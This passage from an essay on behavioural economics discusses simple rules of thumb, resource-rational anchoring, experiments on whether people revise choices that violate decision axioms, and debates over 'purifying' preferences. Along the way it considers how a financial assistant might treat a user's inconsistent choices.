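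DeMiguel and colleagues attribute the result to estimation error. With 25 funds, an optimiser must estimate 350 numbers (25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances) from 120 months of data. The errors in these estimates outweigh the gains from optimising. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the study and reached the conclusion in their title, *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*. A middle course may be sensible. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* argues for models that use a little information, such as how volatile each asset is, and leave out the relationships between assets.

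### Counting the cost of thinking

So far, the simple rule has won on accuracy alone. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, defend rules that lose on accuracy. In simplified notation, the best rule for a person is the h that maximises

E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of using h],

where h ranges over the rules that her brain can carry out. The first term is the expected utility of what the rule leads her to do. The cost covers the time the rule takes and the mental capacity it ties up, valued at what she could otherwise have done with them.

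Suppose comparing electricity suppliers would take the user an hour, which she values at $20, and in her experience such comparisons save her $15 on average. Comparing would then leave her $5 worse off on average. She does better to stay with her supplier unless something goes wrong, even though she will sometimes miss a saving of $120 a year. She doesn't have to work this out herself, which would also take time. Lieder and Griffiths think we already have good rules for most of our decisions, through evolution, learning and childhood development.

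Their most detailed application is to anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to whatever number they start from. In a classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. People then estimated the percentage, and those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates.

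*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) models anchoring as a series of small adjustments. A person starts from the anchor and considers a small change, which she is more likely to accept if the new value seems more plausible than the old one. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters. But every step takes time, so the best number of steps minimises the total expected loss from time spent and error.

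In a simplified version, the anchor is $16 too high, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. The score drops by 1 point for each dollar of error and by 3 points for each adjustment.

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Cost of error | Cost of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | $8 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | $4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | $2 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

She should stop after two adjustments, when her estimate is still $4 too high. If errors mattered four times as much, she should make four adjustments, which would leave her estimate only $1 too high. If time didn't matter, she should keep adjusting until the anchor had no effect.

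To test this, Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, asked people online to predict when a commuter's bus would leave, given the timetable and ten earlier departures. Each participant faced four conditions. Some deducted 30 points for every second the participant took, and some deducted 10 points for each unit of error. The researchers kept data from 24 participants and estimated how far they had moved from their first guess towards the actual departure time.

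| | Errors free | Errors costly |
|---|---|---|
| Time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costly | 19.6% | 42.5% |

As the model predicts, people adjusted more when errors were costly and less when time was costly. The differences between conditions are more informative than the percentages themselves, because even a perfect forecaster could not have known exactly when a late bus would leave and would have scored below 100 percent. The two costs had effects in the same directions in a second experiment, in which the researchers supplied the anchors. But earlier studies had mostly found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the influence of supplied anchors, so the evidence on whether incentives reduce it is mixed.

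### Can these theories excuse anything?

One worry about resource rationality is that people can always invent some burden or benefit that makes a choice look rational. A man who leaves a free $100 unclaimed may have found the form tiresome, and one who spends a week choosing a toaster may enjoy the research. The method that Lieder and Griffiths recommend makes this worry worse, because its last step when a model's predictions fail is to revise the assumptions about the problem or the mind's limits and try again. Someone who does this often enough can fit a model to almost any behaviour.

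Lieder and Griffiths reply that their method turns assumptions about mental limits into precise predictions, and is not a new standard for judging people. Their better defence is that some of these predictions could have failed. In the bus experiment, the researchers set the costs themselves. In another case, a computer program searched for the best way to choose among gambles with hidden payoffs when the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest. The search produced a strategy that nobody had described before: check only the payoffs for the most likely outcome, and take the first gamble whose payoff is good enough. In a later experiment, people used this strategy in just those conditions.

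The theory doesn't justify everything people do. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and matched the best strategy about 55 percent of the time. In some perceptual tasks, people gather more evidence than is worthwhile. Even so, a designer should accept a demand on time or effort as an excuse only if someone has measured it separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

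A more serious problem for both programmes is that a rule can work in one environment and fail in another. If four of the user's five funds hold shares, splitting her savings equally puts 80 percent of them in shares. If her employer adds five more share funds, the same rule puts 90 percent in shares, although her appetite for risk hasn't changed. Anchoring has a similar weakness. Lieder points out that a number someone mentions in conversation is usually relevant, so it makes sense to start from it. A shop can exploit this habit by printing an inflated "original price" on the label.

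Gigerenzer and Brighton accept the general point, and say that no rule of thumb is good or bad in itself. They even built an artificial environment in which take-the-best lost to its more elaborate version. They reply that people have many rules and switch between them. For instance, when a problem is new and people don't know which cues to trust, a substantial proportion wait until two cues agree. This is a fair defence of people who notice that their situation has changed. But a website can change the situation overnight, and the defence doesn't cover people who haven't noticed.

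### What a machine can safely remove

If a bias exists only because thinking takes time and effort, a system that computes quickly and cheaply can remove it without opposing the person's values. The assistant can compare electricity suppliers in seconds for a fraction of a cent, so a comparison that was worth −$5 to the user is now worth almost $15. This serves her values if she was overpaying only to save an hour. If she was staying out of loyalty to the town's utility, a faster comparison gives her no reason to switch. The assistant also has to limit how often it asks for her attention, because asking her to approve ten small savings a week would give her back the work it was meant to take away.

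More computing power won't help where a simple rule is more accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton stress that less information can be better even when gathering information and thinking take no effort. More data could help, depending on what the system is predicting. A company with records from a million homes can probably forecast electricity use better than any rule of thumb. But a million investors' accounts don't lengthen the history of the stock market, so an assistant that replaces the user's equal split with an optimised portfolio may only be exchanging the bias in her rule for variance in its own estimates.

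Correction does the most harm when the user's rule reflects knowledge the system lacks. Suppose the user keeps $3,000 in an account that pays no interest, as her mother did. The user can't say exactly why she does it, but the reason is that work in their trade dries up every few winters. The assistant has eighteen months of bank records with no such winter in them, and it calculates that a locked savings account at 4 percent would earn her $120 a year. If it corrects what looks like an obvious mistake by moving the money, and a bad winter comes, she will have to borrow at a much higher rate and will be worse off by her own standards.

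A designer can sometimes find out which kind of rule the user is following. They can do the calculation for her and see whether she drops the habit, which would suggest she used it to save effort. They can also test her rule against its replacement on new cases. When researchers tested retail managers' rule of writing off any customer who had bought nothing for nine months, it identified inactive customers more accurately than a sophisticated statistical model. Such a test needs an agreed measure of success and enough cases to include the rare events that the rule may guard against. Eighteen months of bank records wouldn't be enough, so the assistant should ask her about the $3,000 before moving any of it.

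## Do people regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes?

The assistant can also ask its user about conflicts between her choices. It might point out that she is keeping shares she wouldn't buy today for $3,000, and see whether she changes her mind. In 2010, the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a similar test of rationality. As Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, someone shows a person an axiom and how her choice violates it. The choice was irrational by her own standards if she then changes it, but rational for her if she stands by it, regardless of what economists think.

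By this test, Savage made a mistake in Paris and Allais didn't, although both favoured the same gambles at first. The test suits a designer who wants to correct people only by standards they accept. But, as Gilboa acknowledges, it also counts someone as rational if she stands by her choice because she never understood the explanation.

### Arguing with people about Allais's gambles

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with imaginary money, then showed each of them an argument against the choices they had just made. People who had broken the independence axiom read Savage's case for it, and people who had obeyed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Few changed their choices, and breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern. But the result was easy to dismiss because the study had so few subjects and no real money at stake.

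In a study published in 2024, Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment with 147 people, who could win real money from their choices. At first, 60 people broke the axiom. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of them changed their choices to obey it. But 33 of the 87 people who had obeyed it began to break it after reading Allais's argument, so the number breaking it only changed from 60 to 61. In *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), Bayle, Dubois and Varaine cite this as evidence that violations persist even after people have heard the case against them.

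That is true of the total, but more than half of the people who read Savage's argument accepted it. At first, people broke the axiom about equally often in Allais's direction and in the opposite one. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations followed Allais's pattern. People seem to have kept or adopted the violations they had been given a reason for and corrected the others.

### Letting people choose the rule first

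People may agree with an experimenter's argument out of politeness. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) therefore had people pick their own rules before making any choices. The 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, went through three stages.

In the first stage, the researchers offered each participant a series of rules that could choose for her. Under the transitivity rule, for instance, if she picked lottery A over B and B over C, the program would give her A over C. If she declined the rule, she would choose between A and C herself. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so she judged the rule without knowing the prizes. Six of the rules were axioms:

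- transitivity
- independence
- independence of irrelevant alternatives: someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B (the dinner guest with the apple breaks this one)
- dominance: she picks a lottery that gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level, and a better chance of reaching some
- branch independence: if two lotteries share an outcome with the same probability, replacing it in both with another outcome doesn't change her choice (Allais's gambles break this one)
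- consistency: she makes the same choice when the same pair comes up again

Another six rules, the control axioms, prescribed the opposite, such as giving her C over A. Nielsen and Rehbeck included them to test whether people would accept whatever rule an experimenter offered. On average, about 85 percent of participants wanted an axiom to determine their choices, compared with about 10 percent for a control axiom.

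In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. People who had asked for an axiom were no better at following it than people who had declined it. The first group broke it 30 percent of the time and the second 24 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

In the third stage, the computer showed each participant every conflict between a rule she had asked for and the lotteries she had picked. She could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of her original or revised decisions might determine her pay. In 47 percent of the conflicts with axioms, people changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom. They dropped the axiom in 13 percent and left the conflict standing in 37 percent. (In the remaining few, they changed both, or changed their lottery choices but still broke the axiom.)

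| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict | Changed lotteries to fit the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
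| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% of 124 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes, but warn against generalising. Other researchers have been less careful. Bayle and colleagues examined 86 papers that cite the experiment and found that 55 use it to support or motivate the view that violations are mistakes.

The average hides large differences between axioms. When Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data axiom by axiom, they found robust evidence for only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, that people revise in favour of the axiom more than in favour of its opposite. Their new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the original findings with smaller effects, but it tested only irrelevant alternatives, so their conclusions about the other five axioms still depend on the original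 data. For all of these except independence, those data come from only 110 participants. There were only seven conflicts involving the opposite of consistency and eight involving the opposite of branch independence. People corrected 79 percent of their violations of consistency, so it would be rash to conclude that they don't see these as mistakes.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people fail to recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. Dominance fits this explanation well. Ninety percent of participants wanted to follow it, more than for any other axiom, but participants left almost half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Few people would knowingly accept a worse chance of winning money, so many of them probably didn't see what was wrong. Those choices would count as rational under Gilboa's test.

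### A reason to choose the worse lottery

Someone might have a reason to knowingly choose a dominated lottery. In an example from Herweg and colleagues' experiment, a computer draws a number from 1 to 100 that determines what both lotteries pay.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20 percent chance of €30. Lottery 1 also offers a 42 percent chance of €9, while Lottery 2 offers an 18 + 20 = 38 percent chance of €9, so Lottery 1 dominates. Lottery 1 pays 0.20 × €30 + 0.42 × €9 = €9.78 on average, and Lottery 2 pays €9.42.

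Now compare the lotteries column by column. If a woman picks Lottery 1 and the number falls in the last column, she gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30. With Lottery 2, the most she can miss out on is €21, in the second column. Suppose that her regret grows with the square of the amount she misses, so that missing €9 feels like losing €0.81, missing €21 like losing €4.41, and missing €30 like losing €9. Her expected regret is then

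- Lottery 1: 0.18 × €0.81 + 0.20 × €9 = €1.95
- Lottery 2: 0.20 × €4.41 + 0.42 × €0.81 = €1.22

After subtracting regret, Lottery 1 is worth €7.83 to her and Lottery 2 is worth €8.20, so she picks the dominated lottery. This happens because her regret grows faster than the amount she missed. If it grew in proportion, she would pick Lottery 1. In 1992, Graham Loomes and colleagues offered 90 people this choice with smaller prizes, and 42 percent picked the dominated lottery.

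Herweg and colleagues focused their experiment on choices of this kind. They tested dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a different version of consistency, which requires people to treat two lotteries alike if they offer the same prizes with the same odds. They left out the control axioms and let all 237 participants, mostly students in Bonn, revisit every relevant choice. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting to follow the axiom and doing so, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it.

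Each participant was tested on four axioms, which gave 948 cases in total. In 59 percent of cases, the person never broke the axiom, and in 16 percent their behaviour had no clear interpretation. Of the remaining quarter, about 70 percent were intentional violations and 30 percent were mistakes. Violations of branch independence, the axiom people break in Allais's gambles, were the most likely to be intentional, at 91 percent. Dominance was the only axiom for which mistakes were about as common as intentional violations.

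Of the participants Herweg and colleagues could classify, 52 percent intentionally broke at least one axiom, 24 percent broke axioms only by mistake, and 24 percent never broke any. But more than half of the participants didn't fit any of these groups, so those who intentionally broke an axiom made up only about 23 percent of everyone in the experiment.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) also found that people stood by choices related to regret, although most of their evidence suggests that people don't stand by inconsistent choices. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about yearly spending in retirement, and presented the same options in different forms. One option was a coin toss between $150,000 a year and a second coin toss between $108,000 and $52,000. Another form of the same option was a 50 percent chance of $150,000 and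 a 25 percent chance of each smaller amount. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense for them to differ.

The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0 percent of the inconsistent pairs of choices they saw. By the end of that session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of the possible number, and intransitive choices from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. Some students chose differently when the screen also showed, greyed out, events that could have happened but hadn't, and this kind of inconsistency showed no sign of falling. Under expected utility theory, such events should not affect people's choices, but a person who feels regret may care about them.

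### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement between Herweg and colleagues and Nielsen and Rehbeck starts in the first stage. In Bonn, only 61 percent of participants on average wanted a given axiom, and only 40 percent wanted branch independence, compared with 82 percent in Ohio. The control axioms may explain some of this, because a sensible rule looks better next to an absurd one. The controls show that people don't accept every rule they see, but not what people would think of the axioms on their own. Herweg and colleagues also described the axioms more precisely and called them "choice assistants" instead of rules, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the controls.

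The researchers also counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had asked for an axiom and then broken it. Their 47 and 13 percent figures therefore exclude people who never wanted the axiom, and who make no error by their own standards when they break it. When Herweg and colleagues dropped such people from their data, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, for instance from 73 to 43 percent for transitivity.

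Including the people who had declined the axioms probably would not have reversed the result in Ohio, because there were so few of them. Judging by how many participants wanted the axioms and how often each group broke them, about 12 of every 100 violations came from people who had declined the axiom. Of the other 88, about 41 ended with the participant changing lotteries and 11 with the participant rejecting the axiom. Even if all 12 were counted as rejections, there would be about 23 rejections and 41 changes of lottery.

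The way the lotteries were displayed made a large difference to how often people broke some axioms. When the displays showed which numbers won each prize, 52 percent of people picked a dominated lottery at least once. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances, ordered from the smallest prize to the largest, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done with theirs. None of these people picked a dominated lottery.

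For the other three axioms, however, between 71 and 87 percent of the clear-cut violations were still intentional with the plain lists. A wish to avoid regret doesn't easily explain this, since the lists don't show what people would have won with the other lottery. The result for consistency is even harder to explain, because the two choices that tested it were identical with the plain lists. Perhaps people liked both lotteries equally. Both experiments made them pick one anyway, so some of these "intentional violations" may be arbitrary picks, like the emigrant's.

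People may also change their choices because they think the experimenter wants them to. In Ohio, participants changed their lottery choices to fit a control axiom in 20 percent of conflicts, although the control axioms were designed to be unattractive. If people follow any rule they are shown that often, a good part of the 47 percent for real axioms has the same cause. This is only a rough guide, because the few who had asked for a control axiom may have been more confused than the rest. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 people that tested only independence. People changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 31 percent of conflicts and to fit its opposite just as often, so that experiment gives no evidence that they changed their choices because they found independence convincing.

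To test whether students revised their choices just because someone had asked, Benjamin and colleagues also asked them about pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9 percent of those, so the question alone wasn't causing the revisions. But the screen showing inconsistent choices pointed out that the two answers differed, which could have suggested to students that they ought to match.

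In Bonn, inertia could push the result in the opposite direction, because participants had to click a button before they could change anything. In about 71 percent of the cases that Herweg and colleagues call intentional, the participant had declined the axiom in the first stage, broken it in the second, and not changed their view of it in the third. They could have ended up in this category by doing nothing in the third stage. Some had surely thought about it and decided to keep their view, but others may just have wanted to finish.

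### Should the second choice count for more than the first?

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat revised choices as better evidence of what people want, because people make them with strictly more information. Benjamin and colleagues similarly assume that advice and policy should rest on what a person would choose after full deliberation and without errors of thought, and they see reconsideration as a way to get closer to that. They also link reconsideration to reflective equilibrium, an idea in moral philosophy in which a person adjusts her principles and her particular judgments until they agree. On that view, dropping the axiom can be as good an outcome as changing the lottery choice.

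Benjamin and colleagues think their assumption is most reasonable for abstract choices that people make in a deliberative state of mind. They don't claim that later choices are always better. If the user decides on Monday to sell her shares on Friday, and on Friday can't bring herself to do it, the second decision may show only that selling feels unpleasant in the moment.

Even then, other things besides the person's information may change between the first choice and the second. For example, she may be getting tired. In one version of the Ohio experiment, participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, so they accepted more rules and had more conflicts to resolve. They left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65 percent at the last.

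Revising towards an axiom isn't clearly a sign of better thinking either. In the online experiment, participants took a test of whether they could resist a tempting wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 36 percent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17 percent. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 percent. This is only a correlation, but if careful thought led people to independence, one would expect the better scorers to favour it more.

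The second choice seems to deserve more weight if the person has understood the conflict, read the best argument for each side, been able to easily change either choice or keep both, and given the same answer on another day. Humphrey and Kruse's participants read an argument for only one side, and might have chosen differently if they had read the other. Benjamin and colleagues come closest to meeting the last condition, because they brought some of their students back weeks later.

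Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that when someone accepts an axiom but makes a choice that breaks it, an adviser might make her better off by giving her something she didn't choose but that fits the axiom. In their data, people kept both the axiom and the lottery choice that broke it in 37 percent of conflicts, and kept the choice but not the axiom in another 13 percent. A program that enforced the axiom for everyone who had asked for it would therefore have overridden choices people decided to keep in half of all conflicts. For dominance the figure would have been 70 percent, although many people would probably have gained in that case. People who kept both the axiom and the choice needn't be confused, either. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Gilboa and two co-authors that a person can hold to a rule in general and still make an exception in a particular case. An assistant that has learned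 that its user accepts a rule should therefore show her the conflict and let her decide.

### From lotteries to other decisions

Most participants in these experiments were students in the United States and Germany, and in Benjamin and colleagues' study participants' choices didn't affect their earnings. More importantly, the decisions weren't typical. Nielsen and Rehbeck chose lotteries that would produce as many violations as possible, while Herweg and colleagues chose ones where regret might give people a reason to break the axiom. The 47 percent and 70 percent figures therefore don't estimate how often people would regard the inconsistencies in their everyday decisions as mistakes.

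Choices between lotteries also lack many of the reasons people have in other decisions. In the experiments, people readily corrected their choices when an extra lottery on the menu had swayed them, because the extra lottery gave them no reason to change their minds. The dinner guest breaks the same axiom, but she would defend her choice as good manners. A designer therefore can't assume that the axioms students treat as binding in the experiments also apply to someone's shopping or family budget.

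Benjamin and colleagues describe a study in which Zhang and Abaluck interviewed people enrolled in Medicare's prescription drug plans. They walked each person through the government's online tool for finding the cheapest plan, then asked whether they wanted to switch. Few did. Some had a plan that someone else, such as a relative, had chosen for them. Others were satisfied enough with their plan and feared that a new one would turn out worse in some way they couldn't foresee. An assistant that compared only prices would have judged nearly all of them to be making a mistake.

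## Is there a true preference beneath an inconsistent choice?

Showing people their inconsistencies doesn't always reveal what they want, and a budgeting assistant can't interrupt its user over every small purchase. Many behavioural economists think a system could often infer what she wants without asking her. On their view, she has a consistent preference that inattention, ignorance or a lapse of self-control has kept from showing in her choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term "preference purification" for reconstructing what a person would have preferred without errors of reasoning and using that as the measure of her welfare.

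### Two prices for one mug

In 1990, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler published an experiment in which students put a value on a coffee mug. The researchers offered one group a choice between the mug and various sums of money. They gave each student in another group a mug and asked whether the student would sell it for each of the same sums. Students in both groups went home with either the mug or the money. Yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

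In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) agree that having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly as someone without one. But that doesn't show whether the sellers' $7.12 is too high or the choosers' $3.12 is too low. Perhaps the sellers exaggerated how much they would miss the mug, or perhaps the choosers hadn't yet noticed how much they would like owning it. The midpoint, $5.12, would be no better justified than either price.

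The threat of exploitation doesn't settle the question either. Suppose one woman would pay at most $3.12 for a mug but wouldn't sell hers for less than $7.12. A trader who bought it from her and sold it back would lose at least $4 each time. Infante and colleagues add that someone who refuses every trade is also safe from money pumps, although what she ends up with depends entirely on what she started with.

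### From "as judged by themselves" to Hausman's defence

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this approach popular with the example of a cafeteria. Customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter, and the director has to put something there. Thaler and Sunstein want her to arrange the food so that customers are better off "as judged by themselves". (Whether she may steer them at all is a separate question.) She can't learn their judgment by watching them, because the same customer takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. So Thaler and Sunstein ask what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The procedure has four steps:

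1. Find choices that vary with something that seems irrelevant to the person's interests, such as the position of the cake.
2. Attribute the variation to a limit on her attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control.
3. Work out what she would choose without that limit.
4. Count her as better off if she gets what she would have chosen.

The third step is the hard one, and few economists have given an exact method for it. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed one in 2001. They imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical gambles with her health, but her answers violate expected utility theory. The doctor fits a formula to her answers, using a function w that turns each probability into a decision weight. For gains, this formula has the same form as Buchak's. The doctor then keeps the patient's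 estimated utilities but replaces the weights with the true probabilities.

We can try this on someone who chose Gambles 1 and 4 in Allais's problem. Suppose the best fit to her choices is u($0) = 0, u($500,000) = 1 and u($2,500,000) = 1.2, with w(1) = 1, w(0.99) = 0.91, w(0.11) = 0.20 and w(0.10) = 0.19.

| | With her decision weights | With the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
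| Gamble 2 | 0.91 + 0.19 × 0.2 = 0.948 | 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 1.01 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.19 × 1.2 = 0.228 | 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12 |

Her purified preferences are for Gambles 2 and 4, so the method would replace the sure $500,000 she wanted with Gamble 2. Savage resolved the same conflict by giving up his preference for Gamble 4 instead. If the estimate of u($2,500,000) had been 1.08 instead of 1.2, the method would have produced the same preferences as his. The method also treats her attitude to risk as a distortion, whereas Buchak regards that attitude as legitimate.

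Hausman defended purification on philosophical grounds in a 2012 book. He defines a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything the person thinks relevant to how much she values each option. On this definition, a preference is more like a judgment than a feeling, so it can be mistaken. He treats preferences as evidence about welfare, because people usually have a fair idea of what is good for them, but he denies that getting what one prefers is what makes a life go well. The evidence is reliable when a preference is self-interested, well informed and free of flaws such as inertia, inattention and overconfidence. When it isn't, he thinks economists should try to remove the flaws before relying on the preference.

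### Ranking only what she chooses consistently

*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) describes a more cautious method proposed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. The analyst first discards choices that are clearly mistakes, then ranks option x above option y only if, in the remaining choices, the person never picks y when x is available. If she picks x in some circumstances and y in others, the analyst doesn't rank them.

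The mug experiment compared different groups of students, but suppose again that one woman has both valuations. Her choices between the mug and a sum of money are as follows:

| Sum of money | When choosing | When selling | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $3.12 | Mug | Mug | Mug |
| Between $3.12 and $7.12 | Money | Mug | Unranked |
| More than $7.12 | Money | Money | Money |

If someone offers her $2 or $10 for the mug, an adviser knows what to recommend. At $5, the adviser can't say whether selling or keeping it is better for her. Bernheim and Rangel accept this and don't try to guess which of her two valuations is true.

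With this method, more evidence can lead to fewer conclusions. If the same woman values the mug at $9 when she receives it as a prize, the unranked range widens to between $3.12 and $9. With enough variations, an analyst might be able to rank very little. The method can also support too many conclusions, because someone who makes the same mistake every time looks consistent. Much therefore depends on the first step, when mistaken choices are discarded. Suppose the woman mistook the sale for haggling and held out for a better offer. Discarding her selling price would leave $3.12 as the only valuation, and the gap would disappear.

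### Misunderstanding an option or failing to pick the best one

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three methods detect the mistakes that researchers are supposed to discard. The paper calls a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, fully knew the person's aims and could always find the best option would have chosen differently. An improvable choice needn't be a mistake, since a customer may be right to skip an hour of comparing electricity suppliers even though a computer could choose better for her.

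Bernheim and colleagues distinguish two main ways in which a choice can go wrong. In a characterisation failure, the person misunderstands her options or their consequences. In an optimisation failure, she understands them but doesn't pick the option that is best by her own standards. She might also have the wrong aims, but they doubt that any evidence could prove this. For example, if a man knows everything sugary drinks will do to his health and still thinks they are worth it, nobody can prove him wrong by citing those facts.

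In the main experiment, 999 people made two kinds of choices. Some were between lotteries, or between a lottery and a sure sum. In the others, both options paid a fixed amount, but at least one amount was written as a formula, such as a fraction of $30. The right answer in these riskless choices was the larger amount. For each option, participants also filled in a table with the odds and payment for every colour of ticket. A wrong entry counted as a sign that they had misunderstood the option.

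Among participants who filled in the tables before choosing, those with correct tables picked the larger amount in 97 percent of riskless choices, compared with 65 percent for those who made errors. So the test works fairly well. But about a quarter of all the wrong choices came from people whose tables were correct. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that some of them didn't trust their own arithmetic and preferred an option that required none.

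The test does not support the idea that people avoid small gambles because they misunderstand them. The researchers set the sums so that someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the sure sum over the lottery half the time. People whose tables were correct took the sure sum 75 percent of the time, and people whose tables had errors took it 67 percent of the time. But the test misses many bad choices even when there is a right answer, so it probably misses more when there isn't one.

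People who doubt a choice haven't necessarily made a mistake, so an assistant shouldn't treat "I'm not sure about this" as an admission of error. Bernheim and colleagues also tried asking people how confident they were and discarding the choices they doubted. In a follow-up experiment with 600 people, they asked participants why they weren't fully confident. For half of the lottery choices, a top reason was that the option they had picked was risky and might turn out badly, which is true of most gambles, including sensible ones. Participants gave a top rating to a reason that implied they could have chosen better, such as having used a doubtful shortcut, for only 22 percent of lottery choices.

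The third method is to look for the same pattern of choices in a setting where it is clearly wrong. In the riskless tasks, as with lotteries, people favoured the option with a plainly stated amount. This similarity may not show that their caution about lotteries is the same kind of error, because it came mostly from people who thought the riskless tasks involved risk, and it weakened sharply when the researchers made the absence of risk clearer.

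### The inner rational agent

All these tests look for particular mistakes. Infante and colleagues doubt that removing every mistake would leave a consistent preference. They argue that this process, called purification, treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them as they become choices. Nobody literally believes this, but Infante and colleagues think economists who purify preferences proceed as if it were true.

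To show what is wrong with the idea that a true preference lies beneath an inconsistent choice, they imagine Joe, an ordinary man who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. If Thaler and Sunstein are right, SuperReasoner's choice reveals what Joe really prefers. They then ask whether SuperReasoner's choice would depend on where the cake is.

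SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no fact or calculation that determines how he should weigh health against enjoyment. If there isn't, even a perfect reasoner might take the cake on one day and the fruit on another. He has Joe's feelings, so he is drawn to whichever item is in front, and no principle of sound reasoning forbids him to go along with this. If a rational person had to settle on a single ranking, SuperReasoner would have to pick one arbitrarily, and his pick wouldn't tell the cafeteria director anything about Joe.

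Infante and colleagues also think that purification has no basis in psychology. People give more weight to whatever they are attending to, which explains why Joe takes the cake one day and the fruit another. Calling one of these states of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. They object to the doctor's formula on similar grounds. A man who picks Gambles 1 and 4 behaves as if he had the probabilities wrong, but the experimenter has just told him what they are and he could repeat them, so it is hard to say what error the doctor is correcting. They don't object if the doctor only needs tidy data for her model. An economist mapping unemployment likewise has to assign one home to a person who has two, but wouldn't claim to have found that person's true home.

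### Can purification do without the inner agent?

Hausman replied that we can often tell what a person would prefer without assuming an inner agent. In his version of the story, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. This is evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, and that he would therefore prefer the fruit if his reasoning weren't flawed. The evidence is about Joe himself, and he can confirm or dispute it.

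Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe's regret depends on the context too. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had gone to the cafeteria hungry with only enough money for the fruit, he might have regretted missing the cake. Asking Joe which moment represents his true self doesn't help, since he may answer differently in front of the mirror and in the cafeteria.

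Hausman seems right about some people and wrong about others. If Joe regrets the cake only when he isn't hungry, his regret reflects only one of his moods. If he also says in the cafeteria, with the cake in front of him, that he wishes he didn't want it, we have much better reason to think he is acting against his own judgment. But this assumes that Joe has a settled view. Hausman himself accepts that sound reasoning needn't produce a ranking of every pair of options, and where it doesn't, there is no true preference for purification to recover.

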